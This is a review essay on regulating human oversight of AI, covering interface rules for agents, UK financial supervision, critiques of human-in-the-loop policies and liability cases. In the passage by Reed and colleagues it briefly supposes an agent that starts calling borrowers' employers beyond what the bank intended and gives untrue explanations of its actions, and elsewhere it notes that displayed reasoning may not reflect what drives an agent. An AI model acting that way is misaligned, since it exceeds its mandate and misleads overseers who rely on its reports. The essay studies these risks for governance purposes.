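The scales have thresholds at which the kind of oversight should change. For example, as a process runs more independently, people might stop watching it continuously and step in only when a defined trigger occurs. A law based on this would require the bank to reassess its arrangement after each important change and to strengthen its controls as the software gained authority.

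A bank would have to know where it was on each scale, but Engin acknowledges that validated measures do not exist yet and that nobody has tested the framework by following real deployments over time. Another problem is that the accountability scale runs from human-dominant to AI-dominant, but software cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense. The scale would make more sense if it measured how responsibility is spread among people and companies.

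Engin therefore proposes regulating the changing relationship between people and AI, with duties that grow as that relationship changes. The framework has not yet been tested. Engin intends it to complement existing frameworks, and does not call for a separate regulator when describing its three scales.

### Regulating what the user sees and controls

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, start with something an inspector can see more easily: the screen. They are concerned with AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with tools. A bank's agent might collect an applicant's payslips, email the employer and update the file. The researchers examined 22 publicly available systems that work in several steps and use tools or take actions. They identified six features that regulators could require, each with its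 own difficulties:

- **A visible record of the agent's plans, reasoning and actions.** This can mislead if the displayed reasoning is not what actually drives the agent, and too much detail can overwhelm the user.
- **Controls to interrupt the agent or take over.** Designers have to decide what happens to actions that are half finished or have just been completed.
- **A "watch mode" for sensitive tasks.** The user has to supervise directly, and the agent limits the information it captures. But people can watch a screen without paying attention.
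- **Rules set by the user, such as when the agent must ask for approval.** The agent may misread a vague rule or nudge the user towards saying yes.
- **A memory that the user can inspect and correct.** This is of little use if the company hides it deep in a settings menu.
- **A display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and whether the sandbox is still secure.** Researchers do not yet know the best way to measure this, and a poor measure could give false reassurance.

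Rules about user interfaces can force changes to the systems behind them. If the law requires a working stop button, the developer has to build an agent that can stop. Feng and colleagues point to existing rules on unsubscribing from marketing emails, accessibility for disabled people and privacy consent. They also want regulators to test the effects on users, because interface rules can backfire. Their study examined designs and did not test whether any of the six features makes people better at supervising agents.

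A statute based on their proposal would list required features, starting with those companies have the least reason to provide voluntarily. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show whether the sandbox is secure. National AI safety institutes and independent evaluators would help check that each feature exists and works as expected.

Feng and colleagues thus accept regulation with a narrow object and specific duties and tests, and would rely on existing evaluators. Checking that a stop button works is easier than checking that people press it at the right time, but it provides less evidence about how well they supervise. A rule about the interface would not give the loan officer more than seven minutes per file.

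### Whether this is just good design

An engineer might object that all this is only good system design under a new name, since competent designers already define the operator's role, test products with real users and plan for breakdowns. The objection is largely right about the content of the duties. Crootof and colleagues take much of that content from human factors engineering, the discipline that designs equipment, tasks and organisations around what people can reliably do.

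But companies do not always benefit from good design. A manufacturer that can shift blame to the driver has less reason to build a safe handover, and a bank may get legal protection from an officer's signature even if she barely reads the file. Feng and colleagues want rules for interfaces for a similar reason. Most of their six features already make products easier to use, but developers might still remove one for convenience or under market pressure.

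Often nobody designs the whole system. The vendor designs the score and the screen, the bank sets the workload, and legislators and courts decide who is liable. The company behind the opioid score could improve its software without removing the doctor's fear of prosecution. Some roles are also supposed to make the system slower or less efficient. Whether lending should be slower so that a person can consider each applicant is a political question, which an engineer cannot settle by testing.

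These replies justify binding rules about how people and machines work together, but they do not show that the rules need their own statute, since existing regulators might be able to impose them. Crootof and colleagues also concede that making a human role effective may not be worthwhile. Their regulatory models come from fields where failures can kill, and they accept that such heavy regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. Audits, disclosure, rights to contest a decision or stronger liability might sometimes achieve the same aim. A bank that audited its score regularly and gave refused applicants a proper appeal might not need the officer's signature on every loan.

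## The case for relying on organisations and existing sector rules

Defenders of existing rules focus on the bank rather than the loan officer, because the bank chose the scoring system, can switch it off, sets the officer's workload and profits from the loans. Its regulator can already ask how it makes lending decisions and penalise it for making them badly. If the officer misses wrong scores, the bank cannot excuse itself by pointing to her signature. It has to find a control that works, which might be a better score, a regular audit or fewer files per day, and lawmakers do not have to guess in advance which is best. A separate law on handovers would give the bank a second set of duties covering much of the same conduct.

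Britain's two main financial regulators have adopted this argument. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, neither proposes AI-specific rules, because both think their existing rules cover AI. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA tells firms not to treat AI governance as a separate compliance exercise.

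### A named manager with a duty of reasonable steps

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm must make named individuals responsible for its regulated activities, and a formal statement sets out each manager's area. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach of the rules in that area. They can also act if the manager breaks the conduct rules, for instance by not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the firm controls that area effectively. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, the manager must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

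Suppose the head of credit is the responsible manager at the bank, and the score is too low for people who have recently returned from parental leave. The bank refuses 300 of them in six months. The FCA could ask whether the head of credit had the score tested on such applicants before launch, whether anyone sent him refusal rates for different groups, and what he did when complaints arrived. It would not need to show that the loan officer should have overridden any particular score. If the head of credit took all reasonable steps, he might avoid personal blame, though the bank would still have to put things right.

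Relying on organisations addresses part of the complaint by Crootof and colleagues that the law concentrates on one person's part in one decision. The head of credit, unlike the loan officer, can hire a second officer or halve the number of files.

### Rules for the model itself

The PRA also has rules on model risk, the risk that a firm relies on a model that is wrong or uses it badly. Its 2023 supervisory statement, SS1/23, sets out principles for how banks should manage this risk. These principles apply to a credit score whether a statistician wrote the formula or a machine-learning system produced it. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability calls the principles "technology-agnostic" but says that they deliberately include factors relevant to AI (Breeden,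 2026).

In October 2025 the PRA and chief risk officers from some of the largest firms discussed how to apply them to AI. The topics included ranking models by importance, explaining their results, independent validation and continuous monitoring. In the example, the bank would ask people who did not build the score to check it for overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of old loans that do not help to predict new ones. The bank would then keep comparing the score's predictions with actual repayments.

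None of these checks relies on the loan officer noticing an error during her seven minutes. But the topics Breeden lists concern the model more than the person reading its output. A bank could validate its score thoroughly without learning whether its officers catch the errors that remain, which is why Crootof and colleagues want the person and the software tested together.

### What firms and regulators say about the existing rules

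In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with regulated firms: one for newer and UK-focused banks, one for the largest global banks and one for insurers. Its summary, published in February 2026, reports support for the PRA's framework at all three. Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance.

Participants were less sure about their own methods. Several said traditional validation, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, could not continue in its current form as generative AI and AI agents spread. They also thought agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted firms to do more to test, monitor and limit what whole systems do.

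The participants had a stake in the outcome, since regulated firms usually prefer fewer rules, and the summary gives no figure for "most". Nobody represented the people whom banks refuse. Still, firms that fear punishment under vague principles sometimes ask for detailed rules, and most of these firms did not. Breeden cites the industry's approval in rejecting the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. That approval is better evidence that firms can work with the rules than that the rules protect borrowers.

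In May 2026 officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that works on risks to the financial system, went further. They warned that having people check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as institutions would have done before generative AI. The Bank's governor chairs the Board, so the two bodies are not fully independent. Their officials agree with Crootof and colleagues on examining the whole process, but expect existing lines of responsibility to cover it.

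The FCA took a similar position in October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the guidance creates no new expectations, but says a firm should be able to identify who oversees its AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) adds that the FCA wants senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand AI risks in their areas, seeking expertise where they need it. In November the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers keep their obligations when the firm uses AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Singapore's financial regulator has also proposed guidelines that emphasise the responsibility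 of a firm's board.

The FCA's findings are mixed evidence for this position. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so when risks appeared, staff had no clear way to report a problem or challenge a decision. Adding the governance later left gaps in accountability. The FCA discovered this without an AI statute, which suggests its existing powers let it examine how firms govern AI. But the firms were already subject to those powers, and the prospect of being held accountable had not made them prepare properly. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance, although 86 per cent of firms in the sector now use AI.

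### When the firm does not control what the system does

The FCA's board asked one of its executive directors to examine whether this approach would survive more autonomous systems. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five roles for a person working with AI:

- an operator uses AI as a tool
- a collaborator plans and acts together with it
- in the "consultant" arrangement, the AI recommends and the person decides
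- an approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared
- an observer sets limits and monitors results while the AI acts continuously

Mills finds the regulatory framework sound and reports that no firm wanted to change the Senior Managers Regime's model of accountability. But Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) shows that his assurance about how well the regime works covers only the operator, collaborator and consultant arrangements. The loan officer barely fits within that group. On paper the system recommends and she decides, but if she signs whatever appears on her screen, she is closer to an approver, a role the assurance does not cover.

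*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) asks why a firm should be responsible for something its AI system did that nobody at the firm chose. It examines UK financial regulation, data protection law, the rules for online platforms and the EU AI Act. The firmest basis it finds for this responsibility is a duty to achieve a result. Under the GDPR, for example, an organisation is responsible for how and why it processes personal data. If it lets an AI agent decide this, it has still made a decision about processing, and the agent's actions count as its own.

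The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. It argued that it had not discriminated, because no human had personally decided to do so and the problem lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

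UK financial firms also have to achieve results, which the FCA sets out in its principles. Reed and colleagues think that the FCA's earlier statements made it unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but they read Mills as leaving the point to future reform of liability. (Whether a court would make the bank compensate a customer is a separate matter.)

In practice the duty is less strict than it looks. Regulators publish guidance, and a firm that followed it may only have to correct the problem for the future. Regulators also rely heavily on firms' governance systems. These can reduce risk but not remove it, so it is hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues conclude that firms face something like a duty of due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but much less strict than an absolute duty.

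Due diligence depends on what a firm could foresee and control, and a firm can foresee and control less when an AI agent chooses how to pursue the goal it is given. A bank might tell an agent to reduce late payments and find that it has started contacting borrowers' employers. Banks have always answered for employees who do unexpected things, but Reed and colleagues think the comparison with agents fails because agents are less predictable. An agent may mistake correlation for cause or take risks that the bank would not, and the explanation it gives for an action may not be the true one. Calling the agent a tool does not help, because legal responsibility for a faulty tool also depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took.

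This argument does more to excuse the bank for a particular action by the agent than for how the bank deployed it. The bank may not foresee calls to employers, but it can foresee that an agent with access to a telephone and a list of contacts will sometimes call the wrong person, and it can remove that access. Reed and colleagues accept this themselves. They say that a firm must restrict an agent by technical means, and that a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough.

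They would keep the existing foundations of regulation and make three main changes:

- **Regulate the suppliers too.** Regulators could require firms to obtain certain promises from AI suppliers by contract, or bring major suppliers directly under financial regulation.
- **Set a standard for AI decisions.** Until better measures exist, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already uses a standard of this kind, the "careful and competent" human driver.
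- **Oversee systems while they run.** Reviewers would need immediate access to logs and test results, clear routes for reporting problems and possibly the authority to suspend a system. Much of this monitoring would itself have to be automated.

Microsoft, a large AI supplier, helped to fund the research, although the first proposal would increase regulation of companies like it. The second proposal would be hard to apply to lending. Loan officers make different mistakes from one another, but a scoring system repeats the same mistake for every applicant it affects, so it could match the officers' overall accuracy and still deny credit to an entire group of people. Together, the proposals support relying on existing regulators but changing their rules.

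### Uses without a strong regulator

Finance suits the argument unusually well because a bank needs permission to operate, and its supervisors can inspect it and penalise individual managers. A small company that filters job applications with AI must follow data protection and equality law, but it needs no licence to hire people, and its managers have no personal duty to a hiring regulator.

Existing rules leave gaps even around finance. Mills reports that about 26 per cent of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. These tools can influence what people do with their money without clearly carrying out an activity that needs FCA authorisation. A chatbot that suggests a pension may be subject to none of the duties that a regulated adviser has when recommending one. According to The Paypers, only 40 per cent of consumers realise that they have no recourse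 if they act on a chatbot's advice.

Defenders of sector rules can reply that the remedy is to fill the gap, and Mills's first recommendation is to adapt the boundary of FCA regulation. The rules could then suit the activity. For example, a hiring regulator would look at whether a filter predicts good work, and a lending regulator would look at repayment. This is sensible where a regulator already covers a related area and is willing to act. Elsewhere, people would have to wait for legislation one sector at a time. If every new set of rules also required a named manager, tests before use and proper logs, legislators would gradually have written much of a general law on handovers.

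### A bank that cannot explain its vendor's system

A firm can be answerable for a decision without having the evidence to explain it. Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant credit in March and she challenges the decision in September. The bank has her application and her score, but the vendor has updated the model twice since March. The head of credit must still account for the decision, but may be unable to find out why the system made it. The lenders that used SCHUFA's scores were in a similar position.

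In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members drawn mainly from finance and technology describe firms that know little about how a vendor's model works or when it will change. Vendors sometimes introduce updates at short notice.

A bank should refuse to buy a system without version records and a right to inspect them. The FCA's outsourcing rules are a precedent. They require firms to ensure that a supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues say that these rules led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms, so the FCA influenced companies that it did not regulate directly. Some participants at the Bank's roundtables expected the market to settle on minimum standards for AI vendors in the same way. Several suggested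 that the Bank could speed this up by bringing the two industries together.

Contracts will not give the bank all the information it needs. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may never learn of a risk: the supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know that it has created the risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together. A bank with enough bargaining power can deal with confidentiality in the contract, but a supplier cannot disclose a risk it does not know about. The bank would have to test the combined system itself to find such risks.

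The UK Treasury can also place a supplier under direct supervision as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury had designated no companies by December 2025, according to Breeden's letter. The regime addresses failure and disruption, so it would probably not cover a small vendor whose score was always available but wrong about parents returning from leave.

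Holding a firm responsible can also discourage it from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues argue that careful monitoring creates evidence that a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. Regulators can weaken this incentive by treating poor monitoring as a failure in its own right and being more lenient with firms that report their own mistakes. The UK's data regulator already says it takes self-reporting into account.

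### How much a manager can know

Some in the industry say it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports this complaint, along with the FCA's answer that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to have some understanding. The lawyer David Rundle says in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's October publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Mills also concedes that firms and regulators still have to work out how the regime operates as systems become more autonomous.

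Managers can be accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, just as they are for other work they cannot check in full. The head of credit at a large bank does not read every file or check every formula. He employs people who can, sets limits, asks for figures and acts on them. With an AI system, he can order tests with planted errors, cap the size of loans it may approve and decide in advance what would make him suspend it. If he cannot learn enough to judge whether the system is safe, he can decline to use it. He might be excused for failing to predict a particular error, but he would have a poor excuse for deploying a system he had no means of assessing.

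That reply works only if regulators are willing to penalise a manager for a careless deployment. Rundle's criticism matters here because, if managers do not know what the FCA expects, a careful one cannot tell when he has done enough and a careless one can claim that he did. Low standards could also become normal. If most banks buy the same poorly understood score, each manager can say that he did what any reasonable manager would have done. The government is reforming the regime to give firms more flexibility, though it promises in *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* to maintain strong standards of accountability.

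Better information about failures would help. The FCA now says firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers. If one bank reported that its credit scoring had marked down parents returning from leave, and the FCA passed the warning on, a head of credit at another bank would find it much harder to argue a year later that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

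## The case against human oversight rules, and who takes the blame

The bank's head of credit can order tests and reduce workloads, but the loan officer still has to check the scores. Some critics doubt that she can do this reliably, however well he manages her. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that oversight rules assume an ability to check algorithms' output that most people lack. He says the rules therefore make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame for errors onto the people who work with them. He writes about courts, police forces and welfare agencies, but thinks much of his analysis applies outside government.

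### What 41 policies expect of people

Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned controversial American tools that score the risk posed by criminal defendants or to children. He sorted them by what they asked for:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does.
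- Fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion over the decision.
- Seven require the person's involvement to be "meaningful".

He thinks all three approaches fail. The first misses most of the systems that anger the public, because in criminal justice and child welfare a person already makes the final decision. It also gives agencies a reason to add someone who merely signs off on the output. The CJEU made that harder a year later in the SCHUFA case, by looking at how heavily banks relied on the score. Many of these laws let people ask for a human review, but they have to know they have that right, and they can use it only after the harm has happened.

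The second approach assumes that people can tell which recommendations to override. Green reads the experiments as showing that they usually override ones they should have followed. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

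Under "meaningful" oversight, the person should also understand the system and consider all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. He also mentions a contrary result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence therefore supports a presumption against relying on overseers, which an agency might rebut with good evidence of its own.

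Green also objects that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This objection is strong if the loan officer's only task is to predict who will repay, but weaker if she knows something the score leaves out, such as the parental leave behind an applicant's drop in income. Green answers that the agency should add the missing factor to the algorithm or stop using the algorithm. But nobody can list every relevant circumstance in advance, which is one reason for giving officials discretion.

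### How an overseer can make a bad system acceptable

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges use COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges to use their discretion and required a list of warnings to accompany the score. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score.

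Green finds this circular. COMPAS can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at it if it may not change any. The court could reply that a score may tip a close case without deciding it by itself. That reply is coherent, but the distinction is hard to check because people often do not notice how much a score has influenced them.

Oversight also lets an agency describe the same system in two ways. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to give job seekers, and praised its objectivity and precision. When critics pointed out its limitations, the service called it a "second opinion" that a person would review.

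Green would object to relying on human oversight even if overseers made no mistakes. If police use of facial recognition is unjust because it expands surveillance, catching every false match does not make it just, and may make it harder to oppose. This part of his argument applies only to systems that are objectionable even when accurate, so it gives no reason to stop a bank from having staff review ordinary credit scores.

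In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply a similar criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", comparing its use to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The phrase suits a remotely operated robot, which sends information to a person and receives instructions back, but a credit score has no way to receive instructions. Because "in the loop" can also mean simply "informed", a company can use the phrase to suggest that someone controls a decision when she only sees it.

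They advise readers to ask what effect the person has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. This advice is more useful than their complaint about the metaphor, because a law can define "in the loop" precisely, as Baum and Laux do. The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how often companies mislead people in this way.

### Green's two-stage alternative

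Green wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is justified before they start. He does not want them to remove the overseer and let the algorithm run alone. Suppose a city council wanted to use the bank's scoring system for hardship loans. In the first stage, it would write a report on whether to use the system. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was, and Green would include police facial recognition. For other uses, the council would ask how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for a decision with those stakes.

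If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

The council would then have to show that its staff could oversee the system. Green suggests running laboratory tests first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would do the work. The council would also explain in the report how it planned to monitor oversight later, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

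In the second stage, the council would publish the report and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, with reports, a public meeting and a city council decision. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

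Green and Crootof and colleagues all want tests with human users, but Green puts the burden of proof on the agency and lets voters or their representatives refuse the system. He hopes that, after a failure, this would shift the argument from the official who missed the error to the leaders who adopted the system. A private bank has no electorate to ask, but its regulator could demand the first-stage report.

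Democratic approval could also give false reassurance. Councillors may struggle to judge a technical report, and if they approve a system that later fails, its managers can point to the vote. The vendor may also have updated the software since the vote. Green calls public participation in these decisions an open challenge.

### Moral crumple zones and liability shields

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can do the same for a machine, by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The technology then keeps its reputation. (This differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.)

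One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover control. The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them on this model, but not yet on this aircraft.

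Certification made the pilots easier to blame. Under American standards, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covered how well the pilot and autopilot worked together, so a failed handover could only count as the pilot's error.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display showed that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the problem to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

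She writes about public perception rather than legal liability. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that a maker can use the person in the loop to shield itself from legal liability. The maker lists the user's duties in a manual, refers to it in the warranty, and then cites any lapse by the user as a reason not to pay. Tesla's manual, for example, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately. The maker can also argue that the injured user was partly at fault, a finding that reduces the damages in most American states and rules them out in a few.

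The article reports that American courts seldom strike down contract terms that limit liability in this way. If the maker does not pay, the injured person bears the cost. The vendor of the bank's score could limit its liability similarly by requiring "review by a qualified person" in its contract, knowing that the officer has seven minutes per file.

### Who was in control, and who paid

Court and official records support only part of this argument. The case that fits it best is that of Uber's test car, a Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she crossed the road with her bicycle. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off while that software was driving. Within days the local police chief said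 that Uber was probably not at fault and that police might seek charges against the driver.

Elish wrote before the legal outcome was known. In 2019 a county prosecutor declined to charge Uber. Federal accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for failing to deal with its drivers' complacency. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. Only Vasquez got a criminal record. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame because she could have braked, but Uber had designed both the car and her job.

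Tesla fared worse in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee could steer and brake, while Tesla controlled how Autopilot worked and how it was described to buyers.

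In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla owed about $243 million: $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

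The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. In November, it was still asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the verdict stands, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla would still owe about $170 million under that limit.

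The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but still made the company pay, so having a human in the loop does not fully protect a company from liability. *Humans Outside the Loop*, published before this verdict, argued that such suits against Tesla were unlikely to succeed. The paper is still right that having a human in the loop can protect a company, because Tesla had won earlier cases by blaming drivers. A warranty also has less force against bystanders like Benavides and Angulo, who had never agreed to it. Even so, the verdict came more than six years after the crash.

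When a company has no overseer to blame, it may try to blame its customer. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada controlled the website, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another.

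Sometimes the nearest human does deserve the blame. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and filed the result without checking it. He chose the tool, could have looked up every case and had a professional duty to do so. He was not a crumple zone, because he had the power, information, judgement and time that Crootof and colleagues ask for.

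Police officers were the first to be blamed after Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 because of a wrong facial recognition match. Green reports that representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the operators. The police chief did too, and said that the detective and the commanding officer had since been disciplined, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Williams sued, but the companies were not defendants. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to stop arrests based on facial recognition alone.

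Apart from the lawyer's fine, organisations paid or owe most of the known money in these cases. Individuals were more likely to face prosecution or discipline. A bank would also normally have to compensate people for its employees' negligence, so the loan officer has more reason to fear losing her job than her savings. The critics are therefore more convincing about punishment and reputation than about compensation. However, these are well-known disputes, and people who settled quietly or never sued may have fared worse.

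### How people divide blame in experiments

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient on faulty automated vehicles.

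The *Benavides* verdict fits this pattern, since the jury assigned twice as much fault to the driver as to Tesla. But he had taken his eyes off the road at 62 miles per hour, so the jurors may have thought his mistake was worse.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked about 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors would, a doctor who had received advice from an AI system and whose treatment had harmed a patient. If the system had recommended the standard treatment, participants were easier on a doctor who had followed the advice than on one who had rejected it. If it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way.

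If real jurors think this way, an overseer has a legal reason to agree with ordinary recommendations and gains little by resisting unusual ones. But both studies used short written scenarios, whereas the *Benavides* jurors heard evidence about how Tesla had designed and presented Autopilot.

### What European liability law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property they used only for work, or for data they used even partly for work. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

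An injured person often cannot show how an AI system failed, so the directive also makes claims easier to prove. Bauer notes that it adds duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm. One of these presumptions applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can still try to rebut these presumptions.

Someone injured in a crash like the one in Tempe could use these rules to claim against the maker, but an applicant denied a loan because of a wrong score probably could not. The directive does not allow claims for purely financial loss or discrimination alone.

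A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped her. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, in which the injured person has to show that somebody was careless. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that carelessness had caused the harm. The Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer finds no successor in progress.

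Wilson and colleagues point out that the draft excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that they had a human in the loop. The bank could have used its officer's signature to make that claim.

Without the directive, the applicant has to rely on national law or on her right to compensation for breaches of the GDPR. Under ordinary fault rules, she would usually have to show who was careless and that she would otherwise have got the loan. But the bank has her file and the vendor has the details of the score, while she has only a letter naming the officer.

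### A model of how large a penalty must be

Companies that buy AI-assisted work from each other can fill part of this gap by contract. Suppose a firm sells credit assessments made with AI and promises that skilled analysts will step in when the system fails. The buyer cannot tell whether the analysts are any good, because their skill rarely shows while the system is working. Bauer models a solution in which the seller promises to pay a large sum if an assessment fails. A seller with good analysts could afford this promise more easily than one without them.

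The promised sum must be large enough to compensate the buyer on average, even though the buyer cannot prove every failure. The seller and its insurers must also be able to pay it, and courts must be willing to enforce it.

Let *v* be the value at stake, θ the probability that the buyer can prove a failure, and *m* the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. The promised sum *L* must satisfy *v*/θ ≤ *L* ≤ *mv*, which is possible only if *m* is at least 1/θ. If the buyer can prove half of the failures, courts must enforce at least twice the loss. In the formal model, θ falls when the buyer checks the work with an AI system built on the same AI model as the seller's, because the two systems are likely to make the same mistakes.

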